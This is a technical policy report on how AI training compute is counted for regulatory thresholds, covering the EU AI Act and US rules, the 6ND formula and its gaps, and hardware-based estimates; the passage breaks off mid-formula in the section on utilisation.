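# Measuring AI training compute and capability for governance: FLOP accounting, capability baselines and model registries

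## Why rules based on compute need an agreed unit

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have used it to decide which models the law should cover. If training a model takes more than a set number of operations (10^25 in the European Union, 10^26 in California), its developer has duties such as notifying an authority or publishing safety information. Most of these duties don't apply to models below the threshold.

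Companies have no common method for calculating training compute, although the legal thresholds look precise. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rule, lets each company choose how to calculate or estimate its total. Two companies could therefore do identical work and report different figures, one above the threshold and one below it. Whether this is a serious problem depends on what the threshold triggers and how many models are close to it.

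### The basic terms

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication on numbers stored with a movable decimal point, much like scientific notation. An integer operation is the same kind of arithmetic on whole numbers. FLOP measures the amount of work, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips does it. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the speed. A cluster that runs at 10^19 FLOP/s for a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, performs 10^25 FLOP.

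People often confuse the number of operations with the number of operations per second, partly because the abbreviations are spelled so similarly. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, quoted a version of the EU text that used "FLOPs", which is easy to misread as a speed, and advised lawmakers to write "FLOP" for the quantity. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act now spells out "floating point operations".

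Almost all the models in question are neural networks. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the model processes tokens and produces a prediction, usually of the next token. In the backward pass, the computer uses the prediction's error to calculate how each parameter should change. Both passes consist mostly of multiplications and additions involving the parameters, so the number of operations grows with the size of the model and the amount of data. In a common design called a mixture of experts, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the count depends on those active parameters rather than the model's total size.

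Training happens in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model most of its general knowledge. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected set of examples to adapt the model to a purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training reinforces those that scored well.

The European Commission defines synthetic data as training data produced by algorithms, including other models, rather than collected from the real world. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. Generating rollouts, synthetic data or a teacher's answers also takes compute, and rules differ on whether to count that compute in the new model's total.

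### Why regulators chose training compute

The main advantage of basing rules on compute is that a developer can calculate it before training, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, whereas a test score requires a model to test. Heim points out that companies have to do this anyway to budget for hardware, since a leading training run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips. The EU's procedure relies on these advance estimates. The Commission expects a provider to estimate the total before a large pre-training run starts, and to notify it within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that the model will cross that threshold. Knowing the total in advance also allows precautions during training, such as tighter security against theft of the model.

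Training costs also rise with compute. Heim estimates that a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly ten times as much as one of 10^25, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a 10^25 run at tens of millions of euros. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and most start-ups without anyone having to define a small company. Heim concedes that this protection weakens as hardware gets cheaper, but he judged in 2024 that spending at the frontier was rising faster than hardware prices were falling.

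Outsiders can, in principle, check how much compute a developer uses. A cloud provider can see roughly how much processing a customer has used without looking at the customer's data or model design. Most capability tests require closer access.

An agreed unit matters only if compute is related to what models can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it performs. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*, contrasts the Perceptron of 1958, at about 7×10^5 FLOP, with GPT-4, which it estimates at up to 3×10^25 FLOP. Heim adds that this link discourages evasion, because a developer who trains with less compute, using the same methods, generally gets a weaker and so less risky model. He also calls the connection between compute, capability and risk perhaps the most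 controversial part of the case for compute-based rules, and better algorithms weaken that connection over time.

For that reason, people who favour compute thresholds mostly want them as a filter. Heim proposes, as do Pistillo and colleagues, that a threshold should trigger closer scrutiny of a model, and that the findings should decide what happens next. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and argues that lawmakers should be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

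### The thresholds and their legal status

The figure of 10^26 entered American policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report on models above that level, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other governments have also used the number. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined it with a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. California's later law, SB 53, also uses 10^26, as do New York's RAISE Act and the rules under South Korea's AI Basic Act.

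Thresholds in proposals for international treaties vary much more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the figures from four of them. Scher and colleagues would monitor training above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit it above 10^24, with a separate ceiling of 10^23 for post-training. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^25. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^25 and prohibit runs above 10^27, and Aguirre independently proposes the same two thresholds.

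Miotti's group would also limit the speed of computing clusters to 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre would limit it to 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster needs a little over three years to reach 10^27 FLOP at the first speed and just under four months at the second. A cap on speed therefore gives inspectors time to notice a forbidden run, which a cap on total compute cannot do by itself.

| Rule | Level (operations) | What the level triggers | Status in December 2026 |
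|---|---|---|---|
| EU Commission guidelines | 10^23 | Indication that a model is "general-purpose" | Current since July 2025; not legally binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | Law; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Reports to the federal government | Rescinded January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | Export controls on model weights | Rescinded May 2025 |
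| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and over $100 million | Safety duties | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reporting | Law; in effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety protocols and incident reporting | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26, through an implementing decree | Safety duties | Law; in effect since January 2026 |
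| Treaty proposal, Scher and colleagues | 10^22 and 10^24 | Monitoring; prohibition | Proposal only |
| Treaty proposal, Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Prohibition | Proposal only |
| Treaty proposals, Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^25 and 10^27 | Licensing; prohibition | Proposals only |

The EU's two figures have quite different legal weight. The 10^23 figure comes from guidelines that, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, are not binding but show how the Commission will enforce the Act. It applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text, and corresponds to the compute developers typically use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. A model above this figure may still be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and a versatile model below it may qualify. The choice of figure was also a matter of judgement. In an earlier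 working paper, the Commission had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of drafts by the law firm Orrick.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold, by contrast, is in the Act itself. Crossing it creates a presumption that the model has "high impact capabilities", and the provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks that could affect the whole EU market or society. The provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Enforcement began only in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

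The 10^25 threshold may change. The Commission can alter it, or add others, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not reopen the Act. By the summer of 2025, France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold appears to be unchanged since.

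The Act gives two examples of developments that might justify a change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim thinks the mention of hardware is misplaced, and he seems right. Better algorithms change what 10^25 operations can produce, while more efficient chips only make those operations cheaper, so that more developers can afford them.

### The case for a common standard

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for a common standard for tracking compute by comparing it to financial accounting. Companies in the United States follow Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, so a firm with accounts at several banks can combine them in one set of books, and an investor can compare that firm with another. Compute has no equivalent standard. Amazon, Google and Microsoft give their cloud customers tools for tracking usage, and large companies keep detailed internal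 logs, but the records do not share a format and sometimes do not match even between divisions of one company. CSET wants standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE to work with the companies that already track compute and turn their practices into a common standard.

The analogy holds for comparison between firms, but it fits the unit itself slightly less well, because firms can count "operations" in different ways while a dollar is the same in every ledger. *Please Report Your Compute* mentions another unit, the multiply-add, which treats a multiplication and an addition as one step and so equals about two FLOP. Suppose a developer counts 6×10^24 multiply-adds and labels them FLOP, which puts its reported total well under the EU threshold. A competitor that performs exactly the same training but counts each multiplication and addition separately reports 1.2×10^25 and has to notify the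 Commission.

Lawmakers have not agreed on the unit either. Executive Order 14110 covered "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act covers only floating-point operations. Under a literal reading, a developer who trained with integer arithmetic could exceed the American threshold without adding anything to the European count. Heim advised the EU to write "operations" without specifying the type. Most training today uses floating-point numbers, so the gap is mostly theoretical, but it would be easy to close.

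Researchers have been no more consistent than lawmakers. *Please Report Your Compute* examined the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three leading AI conferences in 2021 and found that none stated its compute in unambiguous terms, such as a FLOP total. One of the conferences, NeurIPS, encouraged authors to report compute but usually asked only for the hardware and the training setup. The article argues that these details are no substitute for a compute figure and recommends reporting the total FLOP of the final training run, along with the number format. It accepts that including earlier experiments would be more rigorous but harder. It also found that software for measuring operations as a program runs sometimes counted too many and sometimes too few.

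That was an appeal to scientists, who lose little by complying. Companies subject to a legal threshold have a stake in the figure they report, and regulators mostly have to take their word for it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter of November 2026 in which several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on self-declaration, and ask that the EU be able to verify claims about compute. But an inspector can hardly call a figure wrong if the company was free to choose how to calculate it.

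No official European standard is close. *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, notes that the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies for any standard on general-purpose models.

### Whether rough counting is good enough

There is a reasonable case that a detailed accounting standard would add paperwork and false precision for little benefit. The main legal thresholds are at least a factor of ten apart, and nobody chose 10^25 in the belief that 9×10^24 is safe, so a counting error of a factor of two is comparatively small. *Please Report Your Compute* estimated that training compute in the deep-learning era doubled about every six months. At that pace, a developer who undercounts by half will still cross the threshold with a model about six months later. If the threshold is only a filter, the consequences of a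 mistake are also modest, because a provider wrongly included can contest the classification and the Commission can designate a model that was wrongly left out.

This argument is persuasive for models far from a threshold, but many are near one. If models were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and each count could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the 30% of models between 5×10^24 and 2×10^25 would have a doubtful status under the EU's 10^25 rule. Real models may not be spread evenly, but the little evidence available suggests that many are close to the EU's thresholds. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. For the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI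 models, which counted at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 possibly above it. Those 126 are nearly two-fifths of the combined total. Some of them may be uncertain because their developers published very little, so the count is better evidence of doubt about models' status than of clustering near the threshold.

Loose counting also weakens the argument that compute is hard to game. Heim argued that a developer can get under a threshold only by training a weaker model, which holds if the counting method is fixed. A developer who can choose the method can report a figure below the threshold without giving up any capability, and the temptation to do so is greatest for models close to the threshold.

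How much imprecision a rule can tolerate also depends on the consequences of crossing its threshold. Under the AI Act, a borderline model leads to a notification and perhaps a dispute. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so a factor of two in the count could determine whether a project breaches an international agreement.

Some existing rules already depend on differences smaller than an order of magnitude. When one company modifies another's model, the Commission treats the modifier as a provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original model carried systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP when it did not. Otherwise, the test divides the modifier's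 count by the original developer's. If the modifier counted multiply-adds and the original developer counted FLOP, the ratio will be half its true value, even if both counted correctly.

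## Calculating training FLOP from a model's design

A developer can estimate training compute either from the model's design or from the hardware that trains it. The design-based method needs no access to the machines, and in its simplest form it is one formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. The derivation is short and shows which models the formula is inaccurate for.

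### Where the six comes from

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, where most of the computation is matrix multiplication. The computer multiplies each parameter by a number from the list and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter for each token, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token. Running a trained model takes only forward passes, so processing D tokens takes about 2ND FLOP.

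The backward pass takes twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. Suppose X holds the numbers that enter a layer, W holds the layer's parameters, and the output is Y = XW. The computer needs to know how the error changes with W to adjust the parameters. It also calculates how the error changes with X, because the previous layer needs that result for its own calculation. Each of these is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the forward one, as *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, sets out in full. Each takes another 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which makes 4 for the backward pass and 6 for the two passes together.

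This leaves out some small operations, such as rescaling the numbers between layers, and the final adjustment of the parameters, which happens once per batch of tokens rather than once per token. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which replaces 6ND with an exact count for each type of operation, treats both as negligible in FLOP, although they take measurable time on the chip.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to several unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and processed 3.3 trillion tokens:

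6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is below the Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Another model in the same annex has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, so it needs much less computation per token. But it processed 36 trillion tokens, eleven times as many, which brings its total to 1.3×10^23, above the threshold.

D includes every pass over the training data. The developer of a 2.6-billion-parameter model in the annex trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

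Sources differ slightly on which parameters N includes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, leaves out the embedding parameters. These form a table that converts each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers, and looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic. The later Chinchilla study included all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains, and the Commission also includes them all. The choice matters mainly for small models. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the vocabulary as 128,000 tokens, so one such table makes up about 6.5% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but only 0.5% of the 405-billion-parameter version.

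### When attention matters

6ND covers only the work that involves parameters. In a transformer's attention step, the model compares each token with other tokens in the text and combines information from the relevant ones. These operations multiply numbers that the model has computed from the text itself, so their cost depends on how much text there is. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the forward pass, per token, as

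2N + 2 × layers × context × width

The context is the number of tokens that the model takes in at once, and the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. In a standard transformer N is about 12 × layers × width². Dividing the second term by the first gives

attention ÷ parameter work ≈ context ÷ (12 × width)

The backward pass triples both terms, so the ratio is the same for training as a whole.

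Kaplan and colleagues conclude that attention is a relatively small part of the total when the width is greater than one twelfth of the context. That threshold is generous, since at exactly one twelfth the two terms are equal and attention accounts for half the work. Their own models were far from this limit because they mostly used a context of 1,024 tokens. For legal purposes, it makes more sense to start from the error that a rule allows. The Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. By the ratio above, 6ND meets that standard if the context is at most about 3.6 times the width. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, which limits the context to about 0.6 times the width.

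The table below applies Kaplan's attention term to the three sizes of Llama 3, using the layer counts and widths that Meta published. The last two columns give that term as a percentage of 6ND.

| Model | Layers | Width | At 8,192 tokens of context | At 131,072 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 13% | 215% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 8% | 123% |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 4% | 67% |

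The Commission uses a different test. Footnote 13 of its guidelines says that a dense transformer (one in which every token uses every parameter) is large enough for 6ND if its *number of parameters* is significantly larger than one twelfth of the context length. Passing this test does not ensure, as the footnote claims, that the computation that depends on context is negligible. One twelfth of 131,072 tokens is about 11,000, and Llama 3 8B has more than 700,000 times that many parameters, yet at that context length attention would take over twice as much computation as everything 6ND counts. A model with a billion parameters would fail the test only if its context reached about 12 billion tokens, so in practice every language model passes.

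This is probably a drafting slip, since replacing "number of parameters" with "width" would restore Kaplan's condition. The footnote also refers to footnote 16 for support, but the Kaplan citation is in footnote 14. The damage is limited because the 30% margin applies whichever formula a provider uses. Still, a provider who relies on the footnote could leave out most of a model's training compute and believe the Commission had approved the method.

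The mistake matters most around the 10^23 FLOP threshold, where models are small and narrow. The annex does not give the width of its 3.8-billion-parameter model, but 3,072 would be plausible for that size. At that width and a context of roughly 12,000 tokens, attention would raise the total from 7.5×10^22 to 10^23 FLOP.

Other work on small models finds that attention accounts for a substantial share of operations even at modest context lengths. *ForgeTrain* reports 18.8% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model at 4,096 tokens. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) reports 25% to 47% at the same context length.

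Those two papers differ partly because they use different conventions. Most language models are causal, so each token can draw only on earlier ones and attends to half the context on average. *ForgeTrain* counts only that half, while the formula in *Dynamic Short Convolutions* counts the whole context. Halving the attention term would lower the range to about 14% to 31%. *How To Scale Your Model* also counts the whole context and assumes larger layers than Kaplan did, which gives a ratio of context ÷ (8 × width) instead of context ÷ (12 × width). A standard would have to pick one convention, and the obvious choice is to count only the comparisons that the design requires.

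Some designs do require all of them. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so each token attends to those both before and after it. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) estimates that its attention takes about twice as many operations as that of a causal model of the same size, and accounts for about 30% of all training operations in the smallest models. 6ND gives both kinds of model the same total if they have the same N and D.

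### Llama 3.1 as a test case

The short formula works well for very large dense models. Llama 3.1 405B processed 15.6 trillion tokens in pre-training, so 6ND gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta published. In a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Heim and three co-authors compared this with a detailed calculation that accounts for text length. The detailed calculation gave 4.06×10^25 FLOP, a difference they put at about 6%.

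The ratios in the table come close to reproducing the result from Heim and co-authors, who report that about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens and most of the rest used about 8,000. If attention adds 4% to the compute for 95% of the tokens and 67% for the other 5%, the average addition is a little over 7%, nearly half of it from the long texts. This brings the total to about 4.07×10^25 FLOP.

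Both figures are about four times the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the choice of formula does not affect this model's legal status. Heim and co-authors recommend using 6ND for each phase of training in most cases, and a detailed calculation when the hardware-based estimate is far off or when training happens mainly on very long texts.

Even the detailed figure is approximate, because Meta packed several documents into each training sequence and blocked attention between them. A short document therefore needs fewer comparisons than the full 8,192-token window implies. An exact count would require the length of every document.

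Newer models also use forms of attention that need less computation. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention step then uses only those with the highest scores. *IndexCache* (2026) gives the number selected as 2,048. A token at the end of a 131,072-token text therefore attends to 64 times fewer tokens than in standard attention. The indexer still compares every token with every earlier one, but with much less computation. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports 28.4 times fewer attention operations per token at a context of one million tokens.

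Kaplan's attention term would greatly overstate the computation in such models, and 6ND may well be more accurate. But DeepSeek introduced its sparse attention by continuing to train an existing model that used full attention, so calculating the total training FLOP of a model like this requires one formula for the full-attention stages and another for the sparse-attention stages.

### Inactive and frozen parameters

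For a mixture-of-experts model, N should be the number of active parameters. Using the total instead can greatly overstate the training FLOP. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. 6ND gives 9.7×10^24 FLOP with active parameters, just below the EU threshold, but 3.2×10^26 with total parameters, above both the EU's threshold and California's.

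The lower figure, the number of active parameters, is the right basis for the calculation. Heim and co-authors recommend it, and *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses it in its estimates for open models. The Commission's text is less explicit. Its formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers that formula only for dense models. For other designs, its general rule is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which implies counting only active parameters.

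The figure of 9.7×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaves out attention and all training after pre-training. About 3% more would take the total past the EU threshold of 10^25, so this figure doesn't establish whether the model is below it.

Structured sparsity has a similar effect on a finer scale. In the 2:4 pattern that Nvidia's chips support, two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, and the chip can skip them. Heim and co-authors would count only the operations on non-zero parameters, which halves N if the pattern covers the whole model. This reduction applies only to training that used the pattern. If a developer trains a dense model and removes half its parameters afterwards, the calculation for the original training still uses the full N.

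Frozen parameters are ones that a developer leaves unchanged while training other parts of the model. Of the six operations per parameter, two go to working out how that parameter should change, and a frozen parameter doesn't need them. It still needs two for the forward pass and two to carry the error back to earlier layers, so the cost falls from six to four. Heim and the co-authors express this as

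C ≈ (2 × trained parameters + 4 × all parameters) × D

(The original formula uses "active" where this version uses "trained".) If a developer updates only 1 billion parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model, the formula gives 4.02×10^11 FLOP per token, about two thirds of the 6×10^11 for full training. Counting only the updated parameters (6 × 1 billion) would miss almost 99% of the computation.

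The saving can be larger, depending on where the trained parameters are. When Meta added speech to Llama 3, it trained an encoder and an adapter that feed into the input of an unchanged language model. Training them requires propagating the error back through the entire language model, which therefore still takes four operations per parameter. *IndexCache*, by contrast, describes a first training stage for DeepSeek's indexer that updates only the indexer and compares its output with the main model's attention at each layer. That comparison doesn't have to update anything earlier in the model, so the main model should need only its forward pass, at two operations per parameter.

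### Parameters that a model uses repeatedly

6ND assumes that each parameter acts once on each token. Some designs use the same parameters many times per token, so the formula underestimates their training FLOP.

The older example is the convolutional network, common in image recognition, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Its operation count therefore depends on the size of the image as well as the number of parameters. A layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 parameters. Counting two operations per parameter gives about 74,000 for a forward pass, but applying the filters at every position of a 224 × 224 image takes about 3.7 billion.

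Ordinary recurrent networks for text are easier to account for. They reuse their parameters from one token to the next, but D already counts the tokens. Looped language models are harder to account for because they pass each token through the same block of layers several times. A developer can use this design to get the depth of a large model while storing far fewer parameters.

*Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training Ouro-1.4B, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters, took about 3.4×10^23 FLOP. Its developers trained it on 3 trillion tokens with eight passes through the looped block, then on 4.7 trillion tokens with four. Putting the stored parameters into 6ND gives only 6.5×10^22 FLOP, which is about a fifth as much and below the Commission's 10^23 threshold. An honest developer using 6ND could therefore conclude that the model is probably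 not general-purpose, even though its actual compute is more than three times the threshold.

Other looped designs show the same pattern. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) finds that training compute per token rises roughly in proportion to the number of loops. In *LoopMTP* (2026), models with three to nine loops take 2.49 to 7.05 times as much compute to train as an unlooped model of the same size. The multiple is smaller than the number of loops because some layers run only once, so a regulator can't simply multiply 6ND by the number of loops. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), looped models with two, four and eight loops store about 61%, 41% and 31% as many parameters as an unlooped model that does about the same amount of computation per token. Calculating 6ND from stored parameters would therefore count less than a third of the eight-loop model's computation.

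The fix is to count a parameter once for each time a token passes through it. *Parcae* (2026) calls the result the effective parameters. It also separates the loops that take part in the backward pass from those that do not, because developers sometimes skip the backward pass for the earlier loops to save time:

C ≈ (2 × effective parameters with only a forward pass + 6 × effective parameters with both passes) × D

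This is the same 2 + 4 as in the original derivation, so the method can handle looped models. The problem is with the shortcut, which the Commission's guidelines present without mentioning looped designs.

### Models that handle images and sound

A multimodal model, which handles images or sound as well as text, has no single N and D. An image encoder processes patches of images, while the language model processes text. The developer may also train the parts separately at first and then together. For each stage of training, the count therefore has to multiply each part's parameters by the number of tokens or patches that pass through it.

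Suppose a developer trains a 2-billion-parameter image encoder on 5 trillion patches (6×10^22 FLOP) and a 30-billion-parameter language model on 10 trillion tokens (1.8×10^24 FLOP). It then freezes the language model and passes another trillion tokens through it to train a small adapter connecting the two. At four operations per parameter per token, this adds 1.2×10^23 FLOP, for a total of about 2×10^24. Multiplying the combined 32 billion parameters by the combined 16 trillion tokens and patches, then by six, would give 3.1×10^24, which is over 50% too high.

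Sources also disagree somewhat about which parts belong to the model. The Frontier Model Forum adds parts together only if the developer has trained them jointly, at least for a while. Its example is a chat model and a separate safety filter, which work as one system but count as two models. Heim et al. would also add together models that a developer trained separately and combined afterwards. The Forum's rule is easier to apply, but it would let a developer leave a large vision model out of the count by connecting it to a language model without any joint training. For a threshold meant to track capability, the broader rule seems better, as long as it covers only parts that contribute to what the combined model can do.

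### What the count depends on

The main strength of calculating FLOP from a model's design is that other people can repeat the calculation, even before training starts. *ÜberWeb* estimates the training compute of Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 3.7×10^23 FLOP, as do Marchenko and colleagues. The Commission's annex gives the same total for an unnamed model with the same numbers of parameters and tokens.

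These estimates agree because they all multiply 1.7 billion parameters by 36 trillion tokens. If the developer had used 45 trillion tokens, every estimate would be wrong by the same amount, and the arithmetic would not reveal it. Developers also often treat a model's design and dataset size as trade secrets, as Heim and co-authors point out, so outsiders may not be able to do the calculation at all.

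Comparing a FLOP estimate with reported hardware use provides a partial check. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses formulas to estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.9×10^24 FLOP, which it converts into about 2.5 million GPU hours (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training). DeepSeek reported 2.8 million. The figures are close enough to rule out a large error in the formulas, but both rely on what DeepSeek disclosed.

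A formula also describes the training run as planned, and real runs rarely go entirely to plan. Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone while training Llama 3.1 405B. After an interruption, the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats any work done since, but the repeated tokens appear in D only once. Developers may also have the chips recompute intermediate results to save memory, and 6ND leaves out those operations too. The formula can't show how much of this extra work took place, or whether the developer ran unreported training stages.

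## Calculating training FLOP from hardware use

The other way to estimate training compute starts from the machines. A developer multiplies the amount of time its chips spent on training by the speed they achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

The European Commission's guidelines give the formula training FLOP = N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips (not parameters, as in 6ND), L is the duration in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the FLOP for each period separately and adds the results.

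Developers often report N and L together as GPU hours, the number of chips times the hours each one ran. One model in the guidelines' annex, with 1 billion parameters, took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and assumes 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

(The annex prints 6.5×10^23.) The hours come from the model's documentation, but the 50% utilization is a guess, and probably a poor one. For 6ND to give the same total, the model would have had to process about 108 trillion tokens, three times the highest token count the Commission gives for any language model in the annex. Either the chips ran well below half their peak, or the hours include work that 6ND doesn't count.

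The same guess of 50% utilisation matters more for an image model in the annex, which took 200,000 hours to train on the older A100 chip. At an assumed peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s, the total is 1.08×10^23 FLOP. If utilisation were below about 46%, the total would fall under the 10^23 threshold that these examples are meant to justify.

### Finding the peak speed

The peak looks like the easy part, because the manufacturer publishes it. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper from Nvidia, show where the H100's figure comes from. The chip has 132 processors, and the matrix-multiplication units in each can do 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle, at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second:

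132 × 4,096 × (1.83 × 10^9) ≈ 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s

Some hardware specifications quote a speed that only sparse models can reach. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) starts from Nvidia's figure of 360×10^15 FLOP/s for a 72-chip system, or 5×10^15 per chip. The peak for ordinary dense training is half that, so a developer who used Nvidia's figure would double its FLOP count.

The peak also depends on numerical precision. An H100 can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and many runs use both. For these runs, Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak, weighted by the share of operations done at each precision. If half the operations use 8 bits and half use 16, the effective peak is about 1,319 trillion FLOP/s. This is lower than the simple average of 1,484 trillion because the 16-bit half takes two thirds of the time.

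Developers also measure utilisation against different peaks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a training speed of 558 trillion FLOP/s on H100s, which is 56% of Nvidia's published peak but 70% of the 794.5 trillion that the paper treats as achievable. Multiplying the 70% by the published peak would overstate the total by about a quarter. *Format-Aware Fusion* states the utilisation of its 4-bit training as a share of the 16-bit peak, so multiplying that percentage by the 4-bit peak, which is four times higher, would quadruple the count. A regulator would do better to ask for the achieved FLOP/s directly, since H and U are only used to calculate it.

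### Three measures called utilisation

*Model FLOP utilisation* (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's design requires. To calculate it, the developer multiplies the operations per token by the tokens processed per second, then divides by the chips' peak operations per second. *Hardware FLOP utilisation* (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform, including repeated ones. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines both.

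The third measure is the "GPU utilisation" that a chip's driver software displays. It is the percentage of time the chip was running any program, however slowly. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this percentage can stay high while MFU drops, for example when the chip is waiting for data from memory.

The Commission's guidelines define U as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" but don't specify which of the three this is. An engineer could take it to be the number on the dashboard. If the chips were busy 95% of the time with an MFU of 25%, the engineer would then report nearly four times the actual FLOP. Heim and co-authors, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, define utilisation as achieved speed divided by peak speed, and put it between 20% and 60% for most language-model training.

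MFU is the right choice for a total that excludes repeated work, but it makes the hardware method less independent than it looks. Writing out the definition of MFU gives

C = chips × seconds × peak × (tokens per second per chip × FLOP per token ÷ peak)

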